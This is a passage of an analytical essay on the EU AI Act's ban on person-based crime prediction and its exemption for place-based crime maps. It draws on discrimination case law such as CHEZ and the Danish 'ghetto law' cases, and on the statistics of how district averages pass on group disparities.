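# Whether regulating AI by person, group or place stops discrimination or moves it

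## Persons, groups and places as units of regulation

The European Union's 2024 AI Act prohibits police from using AI to score a resident as a likely offender from a personal profile alone, but they may use it to score the resident's street for crime risk. The European Commission explains in its guidelines on the Act's prohibited practices that predicting where crime will happen falls outside the ban because it does not, in principle, involve assessing a specific individual.

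A rule that regulates scores for people but not for places may make a large or small difference to residents. A high score for a street can bring more patrols, and officers on patrol stop people. They may stop fewer people than they would have with a list of names, different people, or the same ones. The same uncertainty applies to any rule that covers one kind of score but not another, in hiring, advertising, tax and insurance as well as policing. It matters a good deal in policing because police routinely score places. Amnesty International UK counted at least 33 UK police forces that had used some form of crime prediction or profiling, 32 of which had used geographic tools.

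### Three units, one set of records

The unit of analysis is what a system scores or a rule covers: a person, a group or a place. A person-based system scores or makes a prediction about a named or identifiable individual. A group-based system gives every member of a group, such as a school, a cohort or a customer segment, the same score. A place-based system scores areas, such as postcodes.

Past crime records can supply data on persons, groups and places. For example, the police might hold a report of a burglary, with its date and address, and a record of the two people they later arrested for it.

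A place-based system needs only the date, the address and the type of crime. Andrew Ferguson, of American University's law school, described an early American tool of this kind at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Law Enforcement Use of Predictive Policing Approaches* (2025). Its designers drew on seismology because some property crimes, like earthquakes, are soon followed by others nearby. The tool mapped boxes of 500 by 500 feet where the risk of a particular crime was high, and police were advised to patrol those boxes or park a car there. It did not use arrest data.

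A person-based system can use arrest records to score individuals. In Operation LASER, a Los Angeles police programme, a person received five points for having a violent crime on their record, and five each for a documented gang affiliation, a prior arrest with a handgun and being on parole or probation. This produced too many names to be useful, so the department added one point for every police contact. The sociologist Sarah Brayne pointed out at the National Academies workshop that each stop raised the person's score and so made another stop more likely. According to the R Street Institute, Chicago's Strategic Subject List used records of who had been arrested together and gave residents scores from 0 to 500.

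A group-level model would, for example, total the same arrests by school and give every pupil the school's score, including pupils who had never had contact with the police.

An assessment of a group or place can become an assessment of a person, depending on how it is used. If a system builds a profile of a type of offender from past cases and then applies it to a specific individual, the European Commission regards that as profiling the individual. If a system uses a street's risk score to assess someone who lives there, the Commission regards the system as person-based, even though the score itself has not changed.

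Changing the unit also does not change the records. Calls to the police depend on who is willing to call, and arrests depend on where officers were and whom they decided to arrest. A map based on arrests therefore carries earlier police decisions into the new scores, just as a list of names based on arrests does.

### Protected attributes, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law forbids discrimination. An insurer that charged customers more for being Roma would be using one. A proxy is a permitted variable that stands in for a protected attribute. If nearly everyone in a postcode is Roma, an insurer can charge that postcode more and so raise prices for almost the same customers without recording anyone's ethnicity.

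Removing an attribute such as race from an algorithm's inputs leaves its proxies in place. Jerry Ratcliffe, a criminologist at Temple University, told the National Academies workshop about a crime-forecasting algorithm that excluded race unless the user switched it on, and he knew of nobody who had. Even with race excluded, the other inputs could still carry information about it.

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as when a landlord turns away Roma tenants. Indirect discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate impact, means applying a neutral rule that burdens a protected group more than others and lacks adequate justification. For example, an employer might set a minimum height for office work that excludes most women.

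Both ideas can apply to a measure aimed at a place. The leading European example is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *CHEZ Razpredelenie Bulgaria AD v Komisia za zashtita ot diskriminatsia* (2015). CHEZ, an electricity supplier, fixed its meters about six metres above the ground in a mainly Roma district of the Bulgarian town of Dupnitsa. Elsewhere it fixed them at 1.7 metres, as Law & Religion UK's *Discrimination, equal treatment, electricity and collateral damage* (2015) recounts. The company said it did this because people had tampered with meters and made unlawful connections. Anelia Nikolova, who ran a grocer's shop in the district, brought a complaint. The case involved no algorithm, but the company based its decision on the district as a whole and put every customer's meter there out of reach.

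In a commentary on the ruling, Simon Cox (2015), a lawyer at the Open Society Justice Initiative, explains that the practice was direct discrimination if CHEZ had chosen the districts because Roma lived in them. If it had not, the company still needed an objective justification for placing a burden on a mainly Roma district that it did not place on others. CHEZ wanted the district compared only with those that had similar levels of tampering, but the Court compared it with the other urban districts that CHEZ supplied. According to Open Society Foundations, the company agreed before the national court's final judgment to move the meters to an acceptable height.

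Discrimination law can still apply to a place-based measure that falls outside a rule written for persons, but someone has to notice the pattern across districts and bring the claim.

### Why choose the person, and why critics object

The European Commission's *Recital 42*, part of the Act's preamble, starts from the presumption of innocence. It says people should be judged on their actual behaviour, not on behaviour that an AI system has predicted solely from characteristics such as nationality, place of residence, level of debt or type of car, without reasonable suspicion based on verifiable facts. The EU's legislators evidently thought it unfair to hold an address against a person, but they did not restrict the scoring of addresses.

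There are reasons to restrict the scoring of people but not of places. One is individual dignity, since a personal score judges someone by the group that person most resembles, while a street's score is not a judgment of any one resident. Fair Trials (2022), a campaign group, raised this objection to personal scores, among others, when it asked for a full prohibition on such uses of AI in policing and criminal justice. A personal score also has an identifiable subject, whom the police can notify and who can ask to see the data and dispute an error, though this helps only if the subject learns of the score. Finally, a map need not lead to an arrest. A project in Newark, New Jersey, mapped concentrations of gun violence, discussed the map with local people and put up street lighting. A ban on scoring places would also cover that project.

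Critics expect systems that predict crime by place to discriminate by race anyway. Rashida Richardson, of Northeastern University, argued at the National Academies workshop that segregation has tied race to place so closely in the United States that most data about places can act as a proxy for race. In Richardson's account, segregation concentrated social problems in poorer, non-white neighbourhoods, police went there in greater numbers, and the systems now base their predictions on crime data from those stops and arrests.

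A prediction about a place can then affect how police treat the people in it. American police need "reasonable suspicion" to stop someone, and courts let them base it on all the circumstances together. Elizabeth Joh, of the University of California, Davis, expected predictions to become one of those circumstances. Joh also described an officer who sees several predictions for one part of town and begins to concentrate on it unprompted. The people there get the officer's attention even though no system has scored them.

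This mechanism is plausible but unproven. A parked patrol car is less intrusive than an officer at the door, and a street's score no longer applies to residents when they leave the street for work.

### The before-and-after test

To tell whether a rule that changes the permitted unit stops discrimination or moves it, compare the burden on the same people before and after the change. The burden is what the police do, such as stops, searches and visits, not the score. Nancy La Vigne, of the US National Institute of Justice, said at the National Academies workshop that police would go on using data to allocate officers even without predictive algorithms, so what they do in response deserves as much attention as the prediction.

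A hypothetical police force keeps a list of 400 people in one district and stops each of them five times a year, for a total of 2,000 stops. After a new law bans the list, the force instead patrols high-scoring boxes on a map of the same district, with one of four outcomes.

- Officers park in the boxes and stop almost nobody. The burden has ended.
- Officers stop each of the 400 people twice a year and leave everyone else alone. The burden has shrunk.
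- Officers still make 2,000 stops, but spread them evenly over the district's 8,000 residents, one stop for every four people. Most of the burden now falls on different people.
- Officers know the 400 by sight and stop them five times a year as before, giving "patrol in a high-risk area" as the reason. The burden has stayed, and there is no longer a list to challenge.

The last outcome is moved harm, in which the same people still bear a burden of comparable size, but through a system the rule does not cover.

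"The same people" can mean the same individuals or the same protected group, and the difference matters in the third outcome. If nearly all 8,000 residents belong to one minority, that minority bears about 2,000 stops a year both before and after the law, although most of the 400 are much better off. Tracking individuals makes sense for someone worried about the presumption of innocence, but someone worried about discrimination should track the group and would call this outcome moved harm too.

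The test also needs a fair baseline. "The comparison point is not no policing," as Ratcliffe put it; sergeants sent extra officers to areas they thought prone to crime long before any algorithm did. If a force was already patrolling high-scoring boxes when the law banned its list, those patrols are a real burden, but only an increase in them after the ban could count as a burden the law moved there.

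A burden can become harder to contest even when its size stays the same. EU Law Analysis (2015) reported that a judge at the *CHEZ* hearing asked whether the company's engineers knew individual customers' payment records when they decided whose meters to put out of reach. Counsel answered that they did not, and that they looked at the situation of the district. Customers also could not appeal. Someone who had paid every bill would have found no error to correct, because the decision used no information about that person.

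### Two questions that are easy to run together

Whether a place-based system burdens one group more than another is a separate question from whether it leads to different treatment of individuals in the same place. People often argue as if answering one also answered the other.

In a hypothetical city with two districts of equal size, a minority makes up 80% of the first district and 20% of the second. Police stop 10 in every 100 residents of the first district and 2 in every 100 of the second, regardless of who they are. Four fifths of the minority live in the first district, so minority residents face 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 2 = 8.4 stops per 100 people, while everyone else faces 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 2 = 3.6. Minority residents are stopped at more than twice the rate of everyone else, even though all residents of the same district face the same risk.

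The reverse can also happen. A police force might patrol both districts equally while its officers single out minority residents in each, and a map of patrols would still look even. District averages cannot show whether neighbours are treated differently, and assuming they can is the ecological fallacy. *CHEZ* belongs with the first case, because every customer in the district had the same high meter and the Court still required a justification.

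### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Legal texts establish which systems a rule covers, and so where a burden could move. Statistical theory shows when a place's average passes on a difference between groups, and how large that difference can be. Simulations let researchers change one assumption at a time, such as how strongly patrols follow recorded crime, but the results are only as reliable as the assumptions left unchanged.

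Records of deployed systems show who lives in the places where the systems predicted crime. They seldom include data from before deployment, and their crime data often measure police activity. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, noted at the National Academies workshop that arrests are the only outcome data available for checking a prediction that someone will offend, and that arrest data include wrongful arrests and omit crimes that led to no arrest.

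Field experiments can separate the effect of police action from other differences between neighbourhoods. Youngsub Lee, of University College London, and colleagues ranked studies of place-based prediction by strength of evidence, placing highest the randomised, real-world tests that checked whether crime had moved elsewhere. Their ranking concerned crime reduction, so an experiment can meet all three criteria and still provide no information about who was stopped.

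Policy changes that removed one kind of information come closest to the before-and-after test, because decision-makers lost one input but could still use others. Many of the best examples come from outside policing, so applying them to patrols requires further argument. Studies of how people game aggregation rules address a different weakness, which is that whoever draws the boundaries of a group or district may be able to satisfy a rule only on paper. Audit methods can detect whether a model that never receives race is using a proxy for it, but the presence of a proxy doesn't establish that anyone bears a heavier burden.

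## Legal texts: which unit each rule covers

Article 5(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act bans scoring people as likely offenders. The ban, which has applied since February 2025, is narrow. It covers only systems that meet all three of its conditions, and some of those are exempt.

### The ban, condition by condition

The first condition is that someone puts the system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose or uses it, so the ban binds software companies as well as police forces. According to the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025), the ban also covers private firms when they do police work on the authorities' behalf, or when a law requires them to look for particular offences, as banks must with money laundering. It does not cover a firm that profiles its customers only to protect its own business.

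Second, the system must assess or predict the risk that a natural person will commit a criminal offence. A natural person is a human being, not a company, so a tax authority can score companies for fraud. The Commission warns that the ban may still apply to sole traders, because a score for the business is also a score for its owner. The offence must also be criminal, so the ban does not cover a system that predicts petty traffic offences or irregularities in tax filings in an administrative investigation.

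Third, the assessment must be based solely on profiling the person or on assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling, as in EU data protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a particular person, such as their reliability, finances or movements.

The exception covers AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. In one of the Commission's examples, police suspect two people of planning an armed robbery because they took part in dark-web chats about buying weapons. The police may then use a system that combines a crime map with number-plate records for the suspects' cars.

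A score for a street fails the second condition because it does not estimate any one person's risk of offending, and the third because it does not profile anyone. Failing either condition puts the score outside the ban.

### How location dropped out

Parliament once wanted a wider ban. In May 2023, two of its committees voted 84 to 7, with 12 abstentions, for a draft negotiating position. The European Parliament's press release, *AI Act*, listed predictive policing systems "based on profiling, location or past criminal behaviour" among the new bans. On its face, the reference to location includes crime maps.

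The amendment that the full Parliament adopted the next month was less clear. It covered risk assessments of groups as well as individuals, and predictions that an offence would occur, but it mentioned location as one of a person's characteristics. A police force could have argued that a map with no personal data was outside that text too.

Parliament then negotiated with the Council, which represents national governments. The final article omits groups, location and past criminal behaviour, and adds the word "solely". Legislators chose this narrower text over a broader one, so its treatment of places is unlikely to be an oversight. They did not revisit it when they amended the Act in 2026. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview now lists nine prohibited practices, the ninth being AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material, but the crime-prediction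 ban still covers only individual assessments.

### How far the Commission stretches "person"

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But they are the fullest official account of how scoring a person differs from scoring a place.

Under paragraph 194, the ban applies whether a system profiles one person or a group simultaneously, so a police force cannot avoid it by running a list of 400 names as a batch. Matching people to a general offender profile does not avoid the ban either, under paragraph 196.

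A force might also try to get around the word "solely" by adding a trivial input, such as the weather, to a personal profile. The Commission tries to prevent this in paragraph 202 by requiring any additional element to be real, substantial and meaningful. Verifiable facts about a crime would qualify. The Commission thinks the ban would probably cover a tool that rates children's risk of future offending by the risk levels of their siblings, friends and parents. However much data such a tool uses, none of it shows that the child has done anything.

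Paragraph 212 excludes crime maps from the ban, but paragraph 213 applies the ban once an AI system adds a location's score to a person's profile. Neither paragraph sets a minimum size for a place. A box of 500 by 500 feet may hold hundreds of people in a city but only a single farmhouse in the country. A forecast of drug dealing at that farmhouse is hard to distinguish from a forecast about the farmer, whereas a forecast that someone will burgle it reveals little about the farmer. The Commission does not discuss this case, but by its reasoning on sole traders it ought to treat the drug-dealing forecast as personal.

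The Commission is more willing to consider the people within a unit when it interprets Article 5(1)(c), the ban on social scoring. The ban covers scores that rate people or groups on their social behaviour or personal characteristics and lead to disproportionate treatment, or to bad treatment in an unrelated context. It normally does not cover scores for organisations, even if they affect people indirectly, as a municipality's score might affect all its citizens through its budget. But under paragraph 173, the ban may apply when an organisation's score combines evaluations of the people in it and directly affects them. The Commission's examples are a company's employees and a school's students.

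A model that totals arrests by school and gives every pupil the school's score could come under paragraph 173. A crime map probably could not, because it adds up incidents rather than evaluations of residents. The Commission also leaves police scoring outside the social-scoring ban if the data are relevant to fighting crime and the treatment is proportionate. Paragraph 173 still offers a workable test for aggregate scores, which is whether the score directly affects the people it is based on, but the Commission does not apply such a test to streets.

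### One street score, four uses

Suppose a police force uses an AI system to score streets using only the date, place and type of past crimes, and an officer consults the scores when deciding whom to stop. Whether the AI Act restricts this depends on how a street's score is linked to a person.

| What happens | Who assesses the person | Article 5(1)(d) | High-risk under Annex III, point 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
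| The officer patrols a high-scoring street and stops someone who is trying car doors | The officer, from behaviour | Does not apply | No |
| The officer stops a driver because the driver lives in a high-scoring street | The officer, from an address | Probably does not apply | Probably not |
| A handset looks up the driver's address and uses the street's score to rate the driver as a likely offender | The software, from personal data | Prohibits it | Not relevant, since the use is banned |
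| A witness saw the driver's car leave a burglary, and the handset's rating supports the officer's assessment of the driver's involvement | The officer, with support from the software | Exception applies | Yes |

The second row is the difficult one. Under Recital 42, people should not be judged by predictions drawn from characteristics such as their place of residence, and the officer judged the driver in a very similar way. But the software assessed a street, and the assessment of the driver was the officer's. Paragraph 213 describes an AI system that combines the two kinds of assessment, whereas here the officer combined them.

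The article could also be read more broadly. It prohibits using an AI system "for making risk assessments of natural persons", and the officer did use one for that purpose. On this reading, it should not matter whether the handset or the officer performs the last step. The Court of Justice would have to choose between the two readings. The Commission's wording favours the narrower one, and so does the third condition, since profiling means automated processing.

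An officer in the second row could also describe the stop in the first row's terms, by pointing to something in the driver's behaviour. The distinction would then depend on the officer's account, which the AI Act does not regulate.

### Whether a crime map is high-risk

A system that falls outside the ban may still be "high-risk", the Act's next tier. Police may use high-risk systems, but the systems must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data governance and human oversight. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, concludes that a system that does not meet all the conditions of the ban will be high-risk. This is correct for a personal risk assessment based on verifiable facts about a crime, but not for crime maps, at least on the Commission's reading.

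Annex III contains the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the list is exhaustive. Point 6 covers law enforcement. Three of its entries concern risk and profiling:

- 6(a): assessing the risk that a natural person will become a victim of crime;
- 6(d): assessing the risk that a natural person will offend or reoffend, where the assessment does not rest solely on profiling;
- 6(e): profiling natural persons while detecting, investigating or prosecuting crime.

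None of the three entries mentions places. In its *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published for consultation in May 2026, the European Commission says the entries do not cover the mapping of locations or geographic areas. A system that gives neighbourhoods "criminality scores" is therefore outside them unless it profiles individuals. The Commission also excludes a system that sets a terrorism threat level for a district of government buildings, partly because the level applies collectively to everyone in the district.

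The draft has a rule against splitting a system up to avoid the high-risk label. If police buy a street-scoring tool from one company and an address-lookup tool from another, the Commission treats the pair as a single system when their joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual. This covers the handset in the table, but not an officer who reads a map and makes the connection unaided. Classification also depends on the purpose the provider defines for the system, so a map sold for planning patrols is not formally a tool for judging people.

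The high-risk rules do not apply yet, even to personal scores. Legislators set August 2026 as the date for Annex III systems, then postponed it through an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. Parliament gave its final approval by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026). European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new date as 2 December 2027.

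Until December 2027, a police force that swaps a lawful personal score for a street score avoids no high-risk duties, because neither score carries any. From then on, the swap will save the force some work, but it will also deprive the people it stops of a right to an explanation. Article 86 of the Act gives that right to people significantly affected by a decision based on an Annex III high-risk system, and the Act gives no such right to someone stopped because of a crime map.

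### Courts that looked past the district

A court applying discrimination law can ask who lives in a district, what burden they bear and why.

In *CHEZ* (C-83/14), a shopkeeper who was not Roma complained about electricity meters fixed six metres up in a mainly Roma district. The Court of Justice held that the Race Equality Directive, the EU law against discrimination on grounds of racial or ethnic origin, also protects someone of another origin who suffers alongside the disadvantaged group because of the same measure. This rule suits place-based harm well, because a measure aimed at a district affects everyone in it.

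In *CHEZ*, the Court also counted the uniformity of the practice against the company. In its view, raising even the meters that nobody had tampered with could suggest that the company regarded all the residents as potential offenders. That is close to the opposite of the Commission's reasoning about the terrorism threat level, in which applying one score to everybody in a district helps to keep a system out of the AI Act's high-risk tier. The two positions are compatible because the AI Act and the Directive address different questions, so a police force could comply with the Act and still breach the Directive.

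Unlike the practice in CHEZ, the Danish Law on Public Housing explicitly uses residents' origins to define a place. A deprived estate becomes a "transformation area", formerly a "hard ghetto area", if immigrants from "non-Western" countries and their descendants have made up more than half of its residents for five years. The non-Western category excludes immigrants from Australia but can include people born in Denmark, as descendants. Once an estate is a transformation area, a development plan must reduce its share of public family housing by 2030, and some tenants lose their leases.

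Every tenant on such an estate faces the same plan, whatever their own origin. In a case about two estates, Ringparken in Slagelse and Mjølnerparken in Copenhagen, the Court of Justice of the European Union did not treat that as enough to rule out discrimination. According to its press release on C-417/23, *Prohibition of discrimination* (2025), the Danish court must compare tenants in a transformation area with tenants on estates that are in a similar social and economic position but below the 50% threshold. It must then decide whether the first group runs a greater risk of losing their homes because of the ethnic origin of the *majority* of residents. A criterion that groups many ethnic origins together can still amount to direct discrimination.

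If the Danish court finds no direct discrimination, it still has to consider indirect discrimination and any justification for it. The government says the law promotes social cohesion. The court would have to ask whether the law pursues that aim consistently when it requires no plan for an equally deprived estate where most residents are not "non-Western". It would also have to weigh the right to respect for the home.

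The Court of Justice did not decide whether the law was discriminatory. Its Advocate General, who advises the judges before they rule, had concluded in February 2025 that the division between Western and non-Western was based directly on ethnic origin (The Brussels Times, *Forced integration of migrants in Denmark can be discrimination, European court rules*, 2025). The two cases went back to the High Court of Eastern Denmark.

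In November 2026 Denmark's Supreme Court ruled on a different estate, Nøjsomhed in Helsingør. It found that using the "non-Western" criterion was neither direct nor indirect discrimination on grounds of ethnicity, according to its announcement, *Om forskelsbehandling på grund af etnicitet* (Højesteret, 2026). Politiken's *En af de mest betændte sager i dansk boligpolitik er nu afgjort* (2026) reported that the residents had waited six years for the decision.

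Denmark's "ghetto law" labels places, which landlords can alter. By the time seven households on one estate had contested their notices to leave, rebuilding had taken the estate below the law's threshold of 1,000 residents, according to MiGAZIN's *Dänemarks „Ghetto-Gesetz“* (2026). A report by the housing company showed how the estate was supposed to avoid a stricter classification, according to the same article.

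The Danish ruling matters for crime maps because the Court of Justice's interpretation binds other national courts that face a similar issue. Looking past the district is therefore part of EU law, but a claimant can still lose. The Danish law referred openly to where residents or their parents came from, and Denmark's highest court upheld it. A map built from burglary reports doesn't refer to anyone's origin, so a claim of direct discrimination against it would be weaker. A claimant would more likely have to argue indirect discrimination and defeat the justification that the police are going where the crime is.

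### When the average is true

The police might defend a map by pointing out that crime is higher on the streets it marks. The US Supreme Court considered a similar defence in *City of Los Angeles, Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department made female employees pay almost 15% more into its pension fund than comparable men, because women live longer on average and so draw their pensions for longer.

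The Court accepted that women live longer than men on average, but still found it unlawful to charge them more for their pensions. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the federal law on discrimination at work, protects individuals, and many women do not live as long as the average man. Those women had paid extra for years of pension they would never receive, and nobody could identify them in advance. The Court noted that actuaries could also find differences in life expectancy by race, so accepting averages as a defence for sex discrimination would have made it hard to reject them for race discrimination.

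Under *Manhart*, accuracy alone does not excuse the use of a group average, but the department in that case had sorted its workers by sex, a protected attribute. A police force that treats people according to their street's average sorts them by address, which is a permitted variable. *Manhart* does not forbid this, even if the average misdescribes most residents. The decision would come closer to applying if a claimant could prove that the police had used addresses in order to sort people by race.

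The Court again focused on the individual in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), where an employer pointed to the balanced totals at the end of its promotion process. Under New York City's hiring-audit law, by contrast, auditors compare selection rates between groups. But *Manhart* and *Teal* are both employment cases, and Title VII does not govern whom the police stop.

### Who could sue over a street score

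The Race Equality Directive is similarly limited to listed areas of life, including work, social protection, education, and goods and services available to the public. The Court of Justice considered that the Directive applied to Danish public housing because letting homes for payment is a housing service. Policing is not on the list, and an officer who stops a driver is not obviously providing a service to the driver. *CHEZ* and the Danish case show how European judges reason about districts, but a person stopped by the police may not be able to rely on the Directive.

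EU data protection law for the police does not clearly cover what the AI Act's ban leaves out. Article 11(3) of the Law Enforcement Directive prohibits profiling that results in discrimination, but the definition of profiling requires personal data about an individual. The Commission says in its 2026 draft that group-level analysis without personal data is not profiling under that definition. A crime map can therefore fall outside this rule for the same reason it falls outside the AI Act's ban.

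Other laws cover the police stop itself. The European Convention on Human Rights forbids discrimination in the enjoyment of rights such as private life. In *Wa Baile v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights found a violation after police checked a Black man's identity at Zurich's main station and the Swiss courts failed to examine properly whether race had been a reason for the check. The AI Act does not govern British police forces, which use crime maps widely, but Britain's Equality Act covers public functions, including policing, and extends to indirect discrimination.

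US residents have fewer legal grounds for challenging discrimination. To win an equal protection claim under the Constitution, they must prove that the authorities intended to discriminate. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), the Supreme Court stopped private individuals from suing over disparate impact under Title VI, the civil-rights law that covers federally funded bodies, including most police forces. That leaves disparate-impact enforcement under Title VI to the federal government, which has been withdrawing from such work since 2025.

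Even where the law allows a claim, someone has to bring it, and EU Law Analysis (2026) describes two routes the Danish tenants used. Tenants from Slagelse contested the termination of their own leases, while those from Copenhagen asked the court to annul the ministerial decision approving the plan for their neighbourhood. A person stopped by the police could take the first route and contest the stop, but would need to find out that a street score had played a part in it. A resident who had not been stopped would need to challenge the decision to send patrols to the area, and a court might doubt that the resident had been harmed.

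An equality body or campaign group might be better placed to sue. In *Feryn* (2008), a Belgian employer had said publicly that his firm would not recruit people of certain ethnic origins. The Court of Justice accepted that discrimination can exist without an identifiable victim. National law determines whether an organisation can sue when there is no such victim.

Getting the evidence would probably be the hardest part of proving a similar pattern in policing. In *CHEZ*, anyone in Dupnitsa could look up and see the meters. A claimant in a policing case would need the map, records of the patrols that followed from it, and records of stops by area and ethnicity. The AI Act offers little help in getting these records, because its main duties to document a system and explain its decisions apply only to systems classed as high-risk.

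## Statistical theory: what place averages pass on and what they hide

Someone who wants to challenge a crime map may have only the map and the census. With these, they can calculate how much more patrolling one group faces than another across the city, but they usually can't find out whether officers treat neighbours on the same street differently.

### From a district's patrols to a group's burden

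The hypothetical city from earlier has two districts of equal size, Riverside and Hillside. A minority, group 1, makes up 80% of Riverside and 20% of Hillside, and everyone else is group 0. This example counts patrols instead of stops. A place-based system allocates them so that each Riverside resident sees 10 a month and each Hillside resident sees 2.

Group 1 again averages 8.4 patrols a month and group 0 averages 3.6. The gap is 4.8 patrols, even though the system holds no data on anyone's group and neighbours get the same patrols.

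The calculation extends to any number of places. Let Sₙ be the score in place n (here, the number of patrols), Xₙ group 1's share of the residents there, pₙ the place's share of the city's population, and m group 1's share of the whole city. Group 1's average is the sum of pₙXₙSₙ over all places, divided by m. Group 0's average is the sum of pₙ(1 − Xₙ)Sₙ, divided by 1 − m. Subtracting group 0's average from group 1's and simplifying gives:

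gap = Cov(Sₙ, Xₙ) / Var(X)

The numerator is the covariance, which measures how much scores and group shares rise together from place to place. The denominator is the variance of group membership across people, where each person counts as 1 or 0, which equals m(1 − m). Here the covariance is 1.2 and the variance is 0.25, so the ratio is 4.8.

Multiplying and dividing by the variance of Xₙ across places gives a more useful version:

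gap = slope × γ

The slope is the rise in the score as group 1's share goes from 0 to 100%, along the straight line that best fits the places. Patrols rise by 8 as the share rises by 60 percentage points, so the slope is 13.3. The segregation ratio γ is the variance of group shares across places divided by the variance of membership across people, or 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36. Multiplying 13.3 by 0.36 gives 4.8 again. *Monotone Ecological Inference* (Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues, 2025) proves the same relation as a link between two methods of estimating group differences. The relation is exact for a place-based score because everyone in a place gets the same score.

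If every place has the same mix of groups, γ is 0 and no place-based score can produce a gap, however uneven the patrols. If each place holds only one group, γ is 1 and the whole slope becomes the gap. In between, a low γ does not guarantee a small gap, because the slope can be steep. Writing r for the correlation between scores and group shares, and SD for standard deviation, the formula becomes:

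gap = r × √γ × SD(S) / SD(X)

Since r cannot exceed 1, the rest of the expression is the largest gap that scores with a given spread can produce. In the example, that maximum is 0.6 × 4 / 0.5 = 4.8, which equals the city's gap.

A high correlation alone is weak evidence of a large gap. Suppose group 1 made up 51% of Riverside and 49% of Hillside, with patrols still at 10 and 2. The correlation between patrols and group share would still be perfect, because there are only two districts, but the gap would be 0.16 patrols a month.

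The measured gap also depends on the size of the places. Merging Riverside and Hillside into one district with 6 patrols per resident brings both γ and the measured gap to 0. But if officers kept spending most of their time in Riverside's streets, the actual gap would remain, so whoever draws the boundaries has some control over the measured gap.

The extra patrols might still be justified, since crime could be five times as high in Riverside. The formula measures the burden, but a court deciding a claim of indirect discrimination would also have to consider the reason for the patrols.

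### When officers choose whom to stop

A patrol car passes everybody on the street, but the officers in it choose whom to stop. People in the same place can therefore be treated differently, so the formula needs another term.

Suppose Riverside and Hillside each have 1,000 residents, and in a year police stop 100 people in Riverside and 20 in Hillside, nobody more than once. Here are three ways those totals could arise, with the percentage of each group that police stop.

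| Officers' behaviour | Riverside: group 1 / group 0 | Hillside: group 1 / group 0 | Whole city: group 1 / group 0 | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| They treat neighbours alike | 10 / 10 | 2 / 2 | 8.4 / 3.6 | 4.8 |
| They stop group 1 more | 11 / 6 | 6 / 1 | 10 / 2 | 8 |
| They stop group 0 more | 7.5 / 20 | 0 / 2.5 | 6 / 6 | 0 |

All three gaps follow from one equation, which rearranges results in Elzayn and colleagues' paper:

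gap = γ × slope + (1 − γ) × d

d is the average difference between the two groups' stop rates within a district. Mixed districts count most, and a district with only one group doesn't count at all, because there is no second group to compare. When officers stop group 1 more, d is 5 points and the gap is 0.36 × 13.3 + 0.64 × 5 = 8. When they stop group 0 more, d is −7.5 points, which happens to cancel the effect of the patrols exactly. So the two groups can have equal stop rates across the whole city even when officers treat them very unequally in each district.

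The value of γ also determines where a remedy would have most effect. In a highly segregated city γ is close to 1, so persuading officers to treat neighbours alike would hardly change the overall gap. In a well-mixed city γ is close to 0, and nearly all of the gap comes from whom officers choose to stop. A difference between neighbours isn't proof of discrimination either, because one group may, for example, be younger or spend more time outdoors.

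### Replacing personal scores with district averages

The same arithmetic applies to a rule that bans scores for people but allows scores for places. The percentages in the table can stand for average personal risk scores instead of stop rates. After the ban, the force gives every resident the average score for their district.

Averaging removes the differences in scores within each district but keeps the differences between districts. The district averages are 10 and 2 in all three rows, so the gap between the groups after the ban is always 4.8. If both groups had the same personal scores within each district, the ban doesn't change the gap. If group 1 had higher scores, the gap falls from 8 to 4.8. If group 0 had higher scores, the ban creates a gap of 4.8 where there was none.

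When each group's average score is the same in every district, γ is the fraction of the gap between the groups that remains after averaging. Suppose members of group 1 score 9 and members of group 0 score 3 in both districts. The district averages are 7.8 and 4.2, and replacing each person's score with the district average reduces the gap from 6 points to 2.16, or 36% of its original size. In a less segregated city, averaging would remove more of the gap.

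Theory alone can't show whether switching from persons to places reduces a group's burden, because that depends on how segregated the city is and how the old scores differed between neighbours. A real police force would also be more likely to build its map from crime reports than from old personal scores, and the reports could produce a larger or smaller gap than the averages would. The effect on individuals is more predictable, since averaging helps a resident with a very high personal score and hurts a neighbour with a score of zero.

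### Working backwards from averages

The district totals alone, 100 stops in Riverside and 20 in Hillside, don't show which row of the table they came from. Researchers have the same problem with elections, because officials publish votes by precinct but the secret ballot hides how each racial group voted. They call trying to recover the missing figures ecological inference.

In *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950), the sociologist W. S. Robinson used the 1930 US census to show how badly averages can mislead. Among people aged 10 and over, the correlation between being Black and being illiterate was 0.203. The correlation between the percentage of Black residents and the percentage of illiterate residents was 0.773 across the 48 states and 0.946 across the Census Bureau's nine regions. The state and regional correlations had the same sign as the individual correlation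 but were several times as large.

For immigrants, even the direction of the correlation changed when Robinson compared places instead of people. About 10% of foreign-born people were illiterate, against 3% of people born in the United States, and the correlation between being foreign-born and being illiterate was 0.118 across individuals. But it was −0.526 across states and −0.619 across regions. Places with more immigrants tended to have less illiteracy, probably because immigrants had settled mostly where the native-born were unusually literate.

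Robinson explained that a state's averages depend only on its totals, such as how many residents were immigrants and how many were illiterate. The individual correlation depends on how many residents were both, and that number can vary while the totals stay the same.

Many researchers took Robinson's example to mean that they should use only individual data. A later reanalysis by a team at Harvard's school of public health suggests that they overreacted. Harvard Medical School reported that the team found higher illiteracy among both Black and white residents in states with legalised segregation, with a stronger effect for Black residents. State education laws were part of the cause, which could not be seen in data on individuals that left out their states. Patrol policy works at a similar level, so without the locations of stops it would be hard to separate the effect of where police went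 from the effect of whom they stopped there.

### What the totals rule out

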